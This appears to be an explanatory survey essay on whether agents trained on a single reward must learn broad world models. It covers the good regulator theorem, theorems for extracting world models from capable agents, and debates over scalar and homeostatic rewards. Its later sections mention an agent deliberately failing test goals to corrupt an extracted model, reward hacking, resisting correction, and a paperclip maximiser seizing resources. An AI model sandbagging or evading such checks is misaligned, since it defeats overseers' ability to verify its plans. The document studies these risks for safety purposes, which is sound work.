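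The last condition is demanding. Extra jobs don't require the robot to remember more if they call for the same decisions, as fetching food and fetching twice as much food would. Even one job for each feature may not be enough when the robot is uncertain. Suppose the water is underground, and the probability of finding it is 0.8 under dark soil, 0.6 under brown soil and 0.1 under pale soil. If the reward for staying put is always 0.5, the robot should go back for water after seeing either dark or brown soil, so it needn't remember which it saw. If the reward were sometimes 0.7, it would have to remember, because at 0.7 only dark soil would justify the trip.

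Forcing the summary to include uncertainty about combinations of features is harder still. Two surveys might both give food and water a probability of one half each, but one might indicate that they always occur together and the other that they never do. Jobs that require only one of the two call for the same decisions after either survey. The robot has to remember the difference only if some job requires both on the same patch.

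One commenter on Wentworth's post took it to show that neural networks trained on very complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. In this analogy, the training data is the first round, the network's weights are the summary, and each new input is the second round. But training doesn't make a network optimal or reduce the stored information to the minimum. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect broader representations from broader training, but doesn't guarantee them in any particular network.

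### Is the summary really a model?

Wentworth says the summary must store exactly the posterior, but *Natural Abstraction* argues that the summary alone doesn't contain the posterior. Suppose that in one field the probability of water is 0.8 under dark soil and 0.3 under pale soil, and in another field it is 0.9 and 0.1. With rich enough games, the smallest summary in both fields is the same single bit, which records whether the soil is dark or pale. You can't tell from that bit alone whether the probability of water under dark soil is 0.8 or 0.9.

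The robot uses the bit differently in the two fields. If staying put is worth 0.85, dark soil justifies a trip in the second field but not in the first. *Natural Abstraction* concludes that the agent's summary and policies must together model the posterior, and that the policies' share may be built in beforehand. So a researcher who probes the robot's memory might find "dark" there and still have to watch its choices to learn what probability it assigns to water.

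Thobani's worry is mainly about the *internal model principle*, a result in control theory that is related to the good regulator theorem but more rigorous. Wonham (2018) asserts, in one general version, that a controller that regulates perfectly and uses error feedback must have an internal model. By Thobani's account, the controller has such a model if its states correspond one-to-one with the states of whatever is disturbing the system, and if it has well-defined dynamics of its own.

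Thobani argues that a rock on a beach can meet this standard. In the example, waves alternate between high and low, and the first wave either throws the rock up the beach or drags it down to the seabed, where it stays. The rock's pattern of radioactive emissions serves as a clock. From the rock's position and its clock, one can work out whether the current wave is high or low, so one can group the rock's states to match the states of the sea exactly. But the rock doesn't use this correspondence for anything. Thobani thinks a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

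Wentworth's summary has a better claim to be a model than the rock does, because an agent that lost part of the summary would get less reward. It may still fail Thobani's test, since a record of which patches had water is closer to a memory than to a prediction. Conant and Ashby anticipated this problem, remarking that "model" has so many definitions that one could seemingly make almost any claim true by adjusting the definition.

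A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes a practical objection from control engineering, that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling or learning anything, yet the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem leaves out time, and its regulator can't observe the outcome it is supposed to control. The post's author replies that the set-up is a toy model for studying optimisation, not a guide to building thermostats, and that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal even when it isn't sufficient.

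Conant and Ashby thought regulators that respond to errors were primitive. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain generates heat after the blood has cooled, but in an icy wind the skin senses the cold and the cow's temperature rises without falling first. A regulator that waits for an error can't remove all variation from the outcome, so Conant and Ashby concentrated on regulators that respond to the cause. They could reasonably choose that topic, but it doesn't support a title about every good regulator. This objection matters less for Wentworth's version, because its conditions exclude the thermostat, which has only one task and can read the temperature whenever it needs to act.

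Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, found a way to cover thermostats too, by changing what it means to have a model. An observer first decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if, somewhere among these, there is a non-empty set K of combinations that the pair never leaves once it is in it. The observer can then interpret each internal state x as a belief about the environment, namely that it is in one of the states that accompany x in K:

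ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in K }.

Suppose a thermostat should keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. At each step, the temperature rises by one degree if the heater is on and falls by one degree if it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 24°C and on at 20°C. Once the thermostat is running normally, the heater is on only when the room is between 20°C and 23°C, and off only when it is between 21°C and 24°C. An observer can therefore read "on" as the belief that the room is between 20°C and 23°C.

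These beliefs also update consistently. If the heater is on and the thermometer reads 22°C, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at 22°C. The thermostat stays "on", so its belief is still that the room is between 20°C and 23°C, which is vaguer but true. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can give it beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The proof is short because the beliefs updating consistently is equivalent to the system never leaving K.

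This result covers every good regulator in their deterministic setting, but it is weaker than Wentworth's. It shows only that an observer can interpret the agent as having a model, and the observer chooses the goal, the set K and the boundary between agent and environment. Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one internal state and so only one belief, which never changes. The thermostat qualifies with one bit of memory and the doorstop with none, so the theorem sets no minimum on how much an agent must know about its world.

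## What success at many goals proves about an agent's model

Wentworth's theorem concerns what an agent must remember about the present state of its world, while Richens and colleagues study what it must know about how that world changes. They prove that if an agent succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, anyone can work out the transition probabilities of its environment from its choices alone, to within a known error. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's internal workings or training.

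### Goals with several steps

The environment in the theorem is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities stay fixed, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions without randomness.

A simple goal specifies some acceptable states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step or eventually. A *sequential* goal is a list of simple goals to achieve in order. For example, the foraging robot might have to reach a wet patch eventually, wait there, and find food at the next step. A *composite* goal consists of one or more such lists, and the agent must complete at least one. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare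 its chances of success with each option. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest list.

The theorem applies to an agent with a failure rate of at most δ on every composite goal up to depth n. It doesn't assume that the agent reasons in any particular way or has consistent preferences.

### How a choice becomes a measurement

Suppose a researcher wants to know the probability that driving on from a certain kind of patch leads to food. The true value is 0.4, but the researcher can't see the field, and can only give the robot goals and watch what it does first. The researcher gives it a goal with two alternatives:

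- wait now, then drive on from that kind of patch 25 times and reach food at most k times;
- gather now, then drive on from that kind of patch 25 times and reach food more than k times.

Waiting and gathering only mark the robot's choice. The robot can always return to the right kind of patch for another attempt, so its chance of success depends only on how many of the 25 attempts lead to food. That number follows a binomial distribution.

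When k is 9, a robot that waits succeeds with probability 0.42 and one that gathers succeeds with probability 0.58. When k is 10, waiting succeeds with probability 0.59 and gathering with probability 0.41. The best robot gathers for every k up to 9 and waits from 10 onwards. It switches at the median number of successes, which is 10 out of 25, or 0.4. The researcher can find this switch by trying each value of k and noting the robot's first action, without the robot making the 25 drives.

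A less competent robot may choose the worse alternative, but only when that alternative is at least (1 − δ) times as likely to succeed as the better one. With δ = 0.1, the robot must still switch at exactly k = 10. With δ = 0.5, it must first wait at k = 9, 10 or 11, which puts the estimate between 0.36 and 0.44. So even if the robot succeeds only half as often as possible, its choices reveal the probability to within 0.04.

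### How accurate the model must be

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of any transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt adds two simple goals to the list and the marking action adds one, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. Some values of the bound are:

| True probability | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Largest possible error |
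|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.007 |

An agent with a low success rate must still have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. For example, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 501 needs a slightly more accurate model than one that achieves nine-tenths of it at depth 51. The bound is also conservative. In the example above, it allows an error of about 0.10, although a robot with δ = 0.1 could not have any error.

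An agent can meet the standard at depth 51 and still treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible, because the possible error is larger than the probability itself. Even a perfect agent would make the same choices on these goals whether the probability was 0.01 or zero, since 25 attempts at a one-in-a-hundred event most likely produce no successes. At depth 501, its choices would differ. An agent with short-range goals has least need to model rare events, such as accidents, which may be the events an overseer cares about most.

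### Agents that look only one step ahead

The theorem guarantees nothing at depth 1, and a second theorem shows that a better proof wouldn't change this. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal about the next state. For each set of target states, it has to know which action is most likely to reach one of them, but not how likely that is. For example, a robot looking for food can choose to drive on rather than wait without knowing whether the chances of success are 80% and 10% or 50% and 40%.

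The proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effect. Every action is then optimal for every one-step goal, whatever the transition probabilities are. The agent's choices are therefore compatible with any value, from 0 to 1, of a given transition probability. The choices still contain some information, and the n log₂ m result gives the average amount in a single optimal policy. They show that the chosen action is at least as likely as the others to reach the target, but an agent can rank actions this way without a transition model.

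### Extracting models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method on a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then queried them with goals of various depths. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps and goals of depth 10. It fell to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200 or more.

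At every level of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because the agents did well on average.

The remaining error probably came from the agents rather than the method. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. If it estimates a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries, it will be off by about 0.03 on average.

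But the agents in this experiment were designed to learn models. Each one estimated a transition table from its experience and planned with it. The extraction method had no access to the table, so recovering it was a fair test of the method, but the experiment doesn't show that agents form models without being designed to.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* provides better evidence on that point, since its agents learned action values without building a transition model. Its method, *P-learning*, reverses Q-learning by holding the action values fixed and adjusting a transition model until it is consistent with them. The paper applied this to a simulated two-jointed arm trained on four goals, each a position for its fingertip to reach. The extracted model also predicted the joints' velocities, which were not part of any reward. New policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal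 at reaching target velocities.

But unlike rock colour, an arm's velocity determines where its fingertip goes next, so an agent that predicts rewards for position has to take it into account. The result shows that a few goals can require knowledge of variables that aren't part of them, but it doesn't show that agents learn about variables with no bearing on their goals. In the same paper, agents with higher returns had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error across networks of different sizes.

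### Simpler goals, random choices and hidden states

The composite goals in the original proof are unwieldy because each has to list every acceptable order of successes and failures, and with 25 attempts there are about 34 million orders. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses goals that an agent can meet in only two ways, with a run of successes or a run of failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of r successes in a row is pʳ and the chance of s failures in a row is (1 − p)ˢ.

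With p = 0.4, the robot should prefer one failure to one success (probability 0.6 against 0.4), one success to two failures (0.4 against 0.36), and three failures to two successes (0.216 against 0.16). Those three choices show that p is between about 0.38 and 0.43. For agents with δ below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than the 1/√n in the table above.

Cifuentes also extends the original result to agents that choose at random, again if δ is below one half, but with a weaker bound. For a probability of 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 51, the largest possible error rises from 0.105 to about 0.19. The limit on δ is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between two opposite alternatives would succeed half the time. That is always at least half the best possible rate, so its failure rate would be at most 0.5, even though its choices would give no information.

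The result covers even agents that can't see anything, because the goals are about the true states of the world and have no time limit. A blind robot could mark its choice with its first action and then act at random until it happened to have made 25 attempts. It would never find out whether it had succeeded. It would only need to know which alternative was more likely at the start. Such a robot would have an accurate transition model but wouldn't know where it was, so success at these goals doesn't require a good state representation.

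Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead of true states, because a blind agent could then be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world. Penalising slow success might also make the result fail.

### Success on average

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the guarantee for every goal with a more realistic guarantee of low average regret over a specified set of tests. Each test is a bet on whether some event will happen, and regret is the fraction of the best possible win rate that the agent loses. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.8. Betting on it wins 80% of the time and betting against it wins 20%, so an agent that bets the wrong way a fraction w of the time has a regret of 0.75w. If its regret on such bets is 0.03, it bets the wrong way 4% of the time. But if the event has a probability of 0.51, an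 agent that always bets the wrong way has a regret of only about 0.04. Low regret therefore requires correct bets only when the probability isn't close to 0.5.

For the either-or goals, Nayebi derives a bound on the average error in the transition probabilities. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of attempts grows, but the other is always at least as large as the average regret. Deeper goals therefore can't make up for incompetence, although they can in the original theorem. An agent can do well on average while knowing nothing about one part of its world, as long as few tests involve that part.

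If the state is hidden, different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations, so in general nobody can recover the true transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Nayebi asks instead what the agent must be able to predict about its future observations. A simple bet shows only whether the agent should consider an event more or less likely than not. To measure the probability, a researcher can let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and vary those odds. With a perfect agent and ten lotteries whose odds are evenly spaced, the typical error is at most 0.05.

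This works even for events one step away, which suggests that multi-step goals matter in the original theorem mainly because repeated attempts give the researcher a scale to measure against. Varying the reward for staying put had the same effect on the robot that had to remember soil colour. Even an agent that looked only one step ahead would need accurate probabilities if it had to weigh them against known odds.

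Nayebi also proves that such agents need memory. Suppose the robot's camera shows the same dry patch on two occasions, but the robot has just passed a spring on only one of them. Underground water is 80% likely on that occasion and 20% likely on the other. If the robot's memory is the same both times, it has to make the same bet, so its regret averages at least 0.375. Unlike Wentworth's theorem, this result doesn't require optimal decisions, but it covers only distinctions that would reverse a confident bet.

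If the tests fall into blocks, such as bets about water and bets about shelter, an agent with low regret must keep in memory the distinctions that matter in each block. Nayebi calls this *informational modularity*. Despite the name, the theorem doesn't require the agent to store the two kinds of information in separate places. The guarantee is also weak for rare blocks. If bets about shelter make up 1% of the tests, an agent with an average regret of 0.01 could lose all of those bets. And as Nayebi cautions, no theorem of this sort can guarantee that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test.

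*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar limit into its theorem. It proves that if an agent can plan well with certain actions in certain states, its policy contains an accurate model of those state-action pairs, but it doesn't prove that the policy models any others. For example, a robot arm that stacks blocks has to know what happens when it picks up a block within reach, but not what happens when it tries to pick up one across the room. The theorem still holds if the agent fails at some tasks, as long as the failures are rare enough and independent of each other.

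### When the world changes instead of the goal

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) keeps the objective fixed and varies the environment. Its theorem therefore applies directly to agents with a single objective, and it implies that they need a surprisingly broad world model to be robust to those changes.

The changes they consider are *interventions*, in which someone alters one variable while the rest of the world works as before. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain. Richens and Everitt prove that if it chooses optimally after every such change, and after random mixtures of them, its choices almost always reveal a full causal model of the variables that affect its utility, whether directly or through the information it acts on. The method is similar to the one that uses either-or goals. The researcher adjusts the mixture until the agent's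 decision flips, then calculates a probability from the point at which it flipped. If the agent has some regret, the errors in the model grow roughly in proportion to it, and weak causal links may go undetected.

Suppose half the patches in a field have moss, and there is water under 80% of the mossy patches and 20% of the bare ones. The robot earns 1 for drilling where there is water and 0.6 for leaving a patch alone. Perhaps water makes moss grow, or moss traps water. Now someone plants moss on every patch. If moss traps water, 80% of the patches will have water and the robot should drill. If water makes moss grow, only half will have water and the robot should leave them alone. Both explanations fit the original field equally well, so a robot that reliably chooses correctly after the planting must know which one is true.

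A new goal in the original field wouldn't require this knowledge. To choose between drilling for water and collecting moss, the robot only needs to know how often water and moss occur, separately and together. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Their transition model includes the effects of the agent's own actions, but it doesn't specify which of two simultaneous features causes the other.

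The theorem is only a limited reply to the narrow claim. It leaves out anything that neither affects the robot's utility nor informs its decisions, such as a mineral deep underground. It also requires the robot to succeed after a very large set of changes. Finally, its proof covers only decisions that don't alter the relevant facts, such as a doctor's diagnosis, which doesn't alter the disease. The proof therefore excludes most reinforcement learning problems, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.

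They also warn that an agent with an incentive to learn a causal model may not be able to learn one. If all the robot's training data came from the original field, it couldn't learn whether moss traps water, however much it was rewarded for finding water.

### From a capable agent back to its training

None of these theorems shows whether an agent uses the model that can be recovered from its choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this about their own theorem, and the simulated arm is an example. It had learned only its four position goals, and a separate planner used the extracted model to work out how to reach the target velocities.

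The method also recovers the true dynamics of the environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. An agent with an excellent model might plan badly, in which case a probe of its internal activity might reveal more of its knowledge than its choices do. To recover beliefs instead, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same calculation then returns that model, whether or not it is accurate.

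Another worry is that the goals are artificial. People don't need robots to bet on how many of 25 drives will succeed. By Nayebi's count, covering every transition in a world with 20 states and 5 actions takes about 50,000 such bets. An agent could be good at many ordinary jobs without being particularly good at these bets. But ordinary planning often involves comparing the odds of two courses of action, as the maintenance robot had to. Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of tasks would also require a world model, but they leave identifying them to future work.

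The largest gap, for the narrow claim, is that the theorems about many goals assume an agent that is already general. A robot trained only to gather food doesn't take goals as input, so a researcher can't pose the either-or questions to it. The theorem implies that no training method can make the robot good at many deep goals without also giving it the necessary knowledge, but it doesn't establish whether training on food alone would ever supply that knowledge.

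### Using extracted models to check agents

Several proposals for making AI safe depend on an accurate model of the world, which people could use to check an agent's plans before it carries them out. But agents may learn to operate in environments that nobody knows how to model. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agent itself. Their method needs only the agent's choices, so it would work even if people couldn't inspect the agent's internal activity. The guaranteed accuracy of the extracted model also improves as the agent gets better at long-range goals, which is when the researchers expect problems such as reward hacking (scoring well in ways the designers didn't intend) to become serious. Richens and Everitt make a similar suggestion for causal models, which formal definitions of harm and deception require.

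The proposal is a long way from practical use. The number of transition probabilities grows with the square of the number of states, so a method that handles 20 states may be impractical for a realistic environment. The researcher also has to specify the states in advance, and a hazard that isn't among them won't show up in the model. Finally, the guarantee holds only for an agent that succeeds at the test goals. If an agent deliberately made bad choices on them, its failure rate would be high and the extracted model could be wrong, even if the agent knew its environment well.

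## Whether the trouble lies in having one number or in asking too little

The claim that training on a single objective gives an agent a narrow world model combines two ideas: that the objective is a single number, and that this number depends on only a few features of the world. A reward for gathering food has both properties, which makes them easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other.

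Suppose the foraging robot earns 1 for gathering on a patch that has food, water, shelter and red rocks, and nothing anywhere else. Its reward is a single number, but the robot has to detect all four features to maximise it. Now suppose it earns two separate rewards, one for each berry it gathers and one for each gram of berries. It has two objectives and still needs to know only about food. (The training loss of a language model is also a single number, although predicting text well may depend on almost anything.)

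A reward that depends on one feature can also demand wide knowledge if it is hard enough to get.

### A simple reward in a complicated world

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, take this last point to its limit. They hypothesise that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Natural environments are so complicated that an agent needs many abilities to succeed in them.
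2. Any behaviour that maximises reward in such an environment must therefore show those abilities, even if nobody rewards them directly.
3. This is true of many different rewards, including trivial ones.
4. An agent that learns by trial and error could acquire the abilities in practice.

Their main example is a squirrel that acts only to minimise hunger. It has to tell good nuts from bad ones, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels about them. For the third step, they imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might need to understand how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, or even build a corporation.

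The argument depends mostly on its second step. If an ability is necessary for earning the maximum reward, an agent that earns the maximum has it, more or less by definition. The open question is which abilities a particular reward and environment make necessary, and the squirrel and the pebble collector illustrate the hypothesis without proving it. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) complains that the hypothesis is too vague to mean much and that its proponents repeat it instead of offering specific evidence.

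They cite some working systems, including agents that learned to play Atari games and robots that learned to grip objects. Their most detailed example is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward of 0 until the end of the game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings and learned to balance territory against influence, although nobody rewarded either. But this is weak evidence about breadth, because any stone on a Go board can affect who wins. The game has nothing like an irrelevant rock colour, so AlphaZero can't show whether an agent learns about things that are irrelevant to its reward.

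Silver and colleagues present the fourth step as a conjecture. They don't guarantee how quickly an agent would learn, and they accept that someone could design environments where learning fails.

Their view of knowledge is closer to the narrow claim than their title suggests. They argue that a rich environment contains far more to know than an agent has room for, so the agent must learn what its life requires. An agent born in the Arctic needs to know about polar bears, and one born in Africa about lions. The pebble collector would likewise learn a great deal about whatever affects its supply of pebbles, but would have no reason to learn the rest. Both sides can therefore agree that an agent needs to know only what helps it earn its reward, but they disagree about how much that is.

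### When a shortcut makes the knowledge unnecessary

The pebble collector's interest in tides is *instrumental*, meaning that it needs to understand them only as a means to something else. If it could do equally well without this knowledge, it would have no reason to understand tides.

Suppose the collector can pick up at most one pebble per step, and a conveyor belt brings it one pebble per step. It can then earn the maximum reward without knowing anything about beaches, tides or people, as long as the belt keeps running. If the belt sometimes breaks down, the collector will do better if it knows how to repair it. If people might switch the belt off, the collector will do better if it can predict when. So a trivial goal permits a narrow world model only if the easy way of achieving it is also secure.

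Impatience can have the same effect as a shortcut. Suppose a collector that knows nothing about tides picks up 1 pebble per step, while one that understands them averages 1.2. Learning about tides takes 1,000 steps, during which the agent collects nothing. Learning increases the total collected only if the agent works for more than 6,000 steps, including the time spent learning. If the agent works forever but discounts later rewards, learning is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.9998. With the foraging robot's γ of 0.9, the agent does better by never learning about tides.

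Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity and uses all available resources to make paperclips. The agent's goal is extremely narrow, but it would need a very broad world model to carry out the plan. Anyone who expects a simple objective to keep an agent ignorant, and therefore harmless, has to explain why broad knowledge wouldn't help the agent achieve that objective.

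### What the critics of scalar reward dispute

Despite their title, Vamplew and colleagues agree with Silver and colleagues that a scalar reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation. So they don't defend the claim that a single objective gives an agent a narrow world model. Their objections are mostly about which goals an agent can pursue with such a reward.

Silver and colleagues suggest combining several objectives into a weighted sum. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a weighted sum can never favour certain compromises. Suppose the robot has three policies. One collects 10 units of food and no water, another collects 10 of water and no food, and the third collects 4 of each. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4, while the better of the extremes scores at least 5. No choice of weights makes the robot prefer the compromise, even if it's the only policy that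 would keep the robot alive.

One of their objections does concern knowledge. If the robot receives only a total score, and water currently adds nothing to that score, the robot can't learn anything from it about finding water. If water later becomes valuable, the robot has to learn how to find it from the beginning. A robot that receives separate scores for food and water can learn about both all along, and change its behaviour almost at once.

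This is a real advantage, but it comes from learning from a water score, which the robot can do without pursuing water as a goal. A robot could maximise food alone while also learning to predict its water score. Silver and colleagues similarly say that an effective agent may use signals other than reward, for instance by predicting what it will observe.

Vamplew and colleagues also concede that a scalar objective could produce an agent with several internal objectives. They say evolution optimises only reproductive success, yet it produced animals with separate drives such as hunger and thirst. They think an artificial agent might develop internal rewards too, but that it would be easier for designers to build them in.

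### When several goals fit into one reward

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Silver and colleagues distinguish this claim about which goals a reward can express from their own hypothesis, which is about the abilities an agent develops in pursuing a reward.

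A single policy is easy to express as a reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) uses a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the desired action and −1 otherwise. But a designer might accept several policies and not mixtures of them, and Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some such tasks have no suitable *Markov reward*, which is one that depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state).

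Suppose the robot moves back and forth between two patches whatever action it takes, and its designer wants it to gather on one and wait on the other, but doesn't mind which is which. If both policies are optimal, then gathering and waiting must both be optimal on each patch, so gathering on both patches is also optimal, which the designer didn't want. Abel and colleagues sampled random tasks of this kind in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the tasks were inexpressible.

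Adding memory solves the problem. If the state includes what the robot did on the previous patch, the reward can be 1 whenever it does the opposite. The reward is still one number, but the robot has to keep track of one more fact.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when a reward can express a goal. They treat a goal as a preference between *prospects*, meaning probability distributions over histories, and consider five axioms:

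- *Completeness*: the preference ranks any two prospects, or counts them as equally good.
- *Transitivity*: it never goes round in a circle.
- *Independence*: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same experience t before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor γ(t).

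The first four axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory, and they guarantee a utility u(h) for every history h. A designer can then reward each step by how much it raises u. That reward is a single number, but calculating it may require the whole history. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward based only on the latest observation and action is possible exactly when the fifth axiom also holds.

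Goals with constraints can violate these axioms. Suppose the robot should gather as much food as possible while averaging at least 5 units of water. Plan A yields 6 food and 5 water, and plan B yields 10 food and no water, so A is better because B violates the constraint. Plan C yields no food and 10 water. Tossing a coin between A and C gives an average of 3 food and 7.5 water, while tossing one between B and C gives an average of 5 of each. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, so the one with B is better because it yields more food. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same structure.

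In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question whether goals should have to satisfy the axioms, and they recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals. The completeness axiom, for example, rules out values that can't be compared, such as happiness and justice in some philosophers' view. In *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), Abel and Ho treat reward as a notation in which a number such as 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the whole reward function expresses.

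These results concern which behaviour a reward can favour, and they don't settle how much an agent must know. Abel and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether reward can also produce the right kind of cognition.

### A robot with two needs

Suppose the robot has a food level and a water level, which fall each day by amounts that vary with the weather. It then has time to visit one patch, where it can raise either its food or water level by 3, depending on what the patch holds. Its reward that day is the lower of the two levels after the visit.

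One morning its food level is 6 and its water level is 2. The table compares this reward with two others that a designer might have chosen:

| Daily reward | After visiting a food patch (food 9, water 2) | After visiting a water patch (food 6, water 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower of the two levels | 2 | 5 |
| 0.6 × food + 0.4 × water | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| −0.6 × (food − 5)² − 0.4 × (water − 5)² | −13.2 | −0.6 |

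With the first reward, the robot should look for water. If the levels were reversed, it should look for food, even in the same field. It therefore has to detect food and water and keep track of its own levels. To choose well for one day, it only needs to know which level is lower, but it needs the levels themselves to predict the reward, and some idea of how fast each one falls to plan further ahead. If the robot measures both levels in whole units from 0 to 10, the 16 kinds of patch become 16 × 11 × 11 = 1,936 states. It can still ignore rock colour, and shelter too unless shelter slows the loss of water.

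Like the first reward, the second includes both needs, but it adds 1.8 for each visit to a food patch and 1.2 for each visit to a water patch, whatever the levels are. The robot should always choose food, so it doesn't need to detect water or monitor either level.

The robot's body could make water matter again without any change to the weights. If its food tank were full, more food would earn it no reward, so it would do better to fetch water. If it stopped working when its water ran out, it would lose all later reward, so it would have to watch its water level.

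The first reward is consistent with a theorem that Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They show that a Markov reward can rank policies by a combination of several returns only if the combination amounts to a weighted sum. A Markov reward therefore can't rank policies by the lower of two returns, unless one return is never higher than the other. But the theorem applies to returns, which are expected totals over the robot's whole life. The robot's reward uses its current levels, which are part of the state, and any function of the state can serve as a Markov reward.

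The two criteria can also favour very different behaviour. In the earlier example with three policies, a robot could toss a coin at the start and then collect only food or only water for the rest of its life. Its expected totals are 5 food and 5 water, so the lower of the two is 5, compared with 4 for the compromise policy. But in every actual life, it collects no food or no water. A reward based on current levels penalises this because the levels reflect what the robot has neglected so far.

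### Claims about safety and claims about knowledge

*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas, 2025) proposes a formula for safer agents, which the third reward in the table follows. *Homeostasis* means keeping variables near their target levels, so that too much is as bad as too little. The formula squares each variable's deviation from its target. This makes one large shortfall worse than several small ones, so the agent can't make up for a lack of water by eating twice as much. Although Pihlakas calls the approach multi-objective, the formula adds everything up into a single number.

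The benefits Pihlakas expects concern behaviour. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips has little to gain from making more, so it has less reason to go to extremes. If it also expects its targets to change, it should have less reason to resist correction. Pihlakas's *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024) introduces eight environments that test for failures such as pursuing one objective at the expense of the others or using up shared resources.

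An agent that has made its 100 paperclips could still devote enormous effort to making sure nobody takes them. Pihlakas proposes applying diminishing returns to precautions as well, so that extra certainty soon stops being worth the effort. Pihlakas also acknowledges that a need the agent can never satisfy might take up all its attention, and that the agent would have to give up on some goals.

Vamplew and colleagues want agents to keep objectives separate for somewhat different reasons. A self-driving car that scored travel time, energy use and expected harm separately could explain which trade-off it had made. It could also recognise when it was unsure which trade-off people would want, and ask them or stop safely.

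An agent could have these safety advantages without having a broad world model. The thermostat that keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C is homeostatic but needs only one bit of memory. Conversely, the pebble collector might know a great deal about people and still treat them only as a means of getting pebbles.

An agent given another need must know about more of the world only if that need depends on something it could otherwise ignore. The robot with two needs has to know about food, water and its own levels, but it has no reason to notice that it is driving over someone's crops unless the damage affects those levels or its designer adds the crops to its reward.

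## What is found inside agents trained on one reward

In a version of Othello with a button that wins the game at once, an agent trained to win would learn to press the button on its first move and would have no reason to learn anything else about the game. People who study AI alignment have used this example to argue about how reward affects a world model.

One side concludes that a fully optimised agent may have an arbitrarily poor model, because an agent can earn just as much reward with any model that is value-equivalent to the true one. A real example is a program that plays chess endgames perfectly by looking up moves in a table, which gives the best move in every position with only a few pieces left. Computing the table required a model of chess, but the finished table doesn't contain one.

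The other side replies that developers rarely train large networks until no improvement is possible, because the last gains take too much computing. Many networks also produce the same optimal behaviour, some with a model of the board and others with rules of thumb. What an agent retains would then depend on its network's initial state and on which changes the training algorithm makes most easily.

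The first side concedes that a large language model installed in a robot would probably keep most of its general knowledge, since it has plenty of capacity and nobody would train it long enough to lose that knowledge. But a small, fast controller trained to copy the robot might keep much less. An overseer who had learned to read the large model's representation of its surroundings might then find none to read in the controller.

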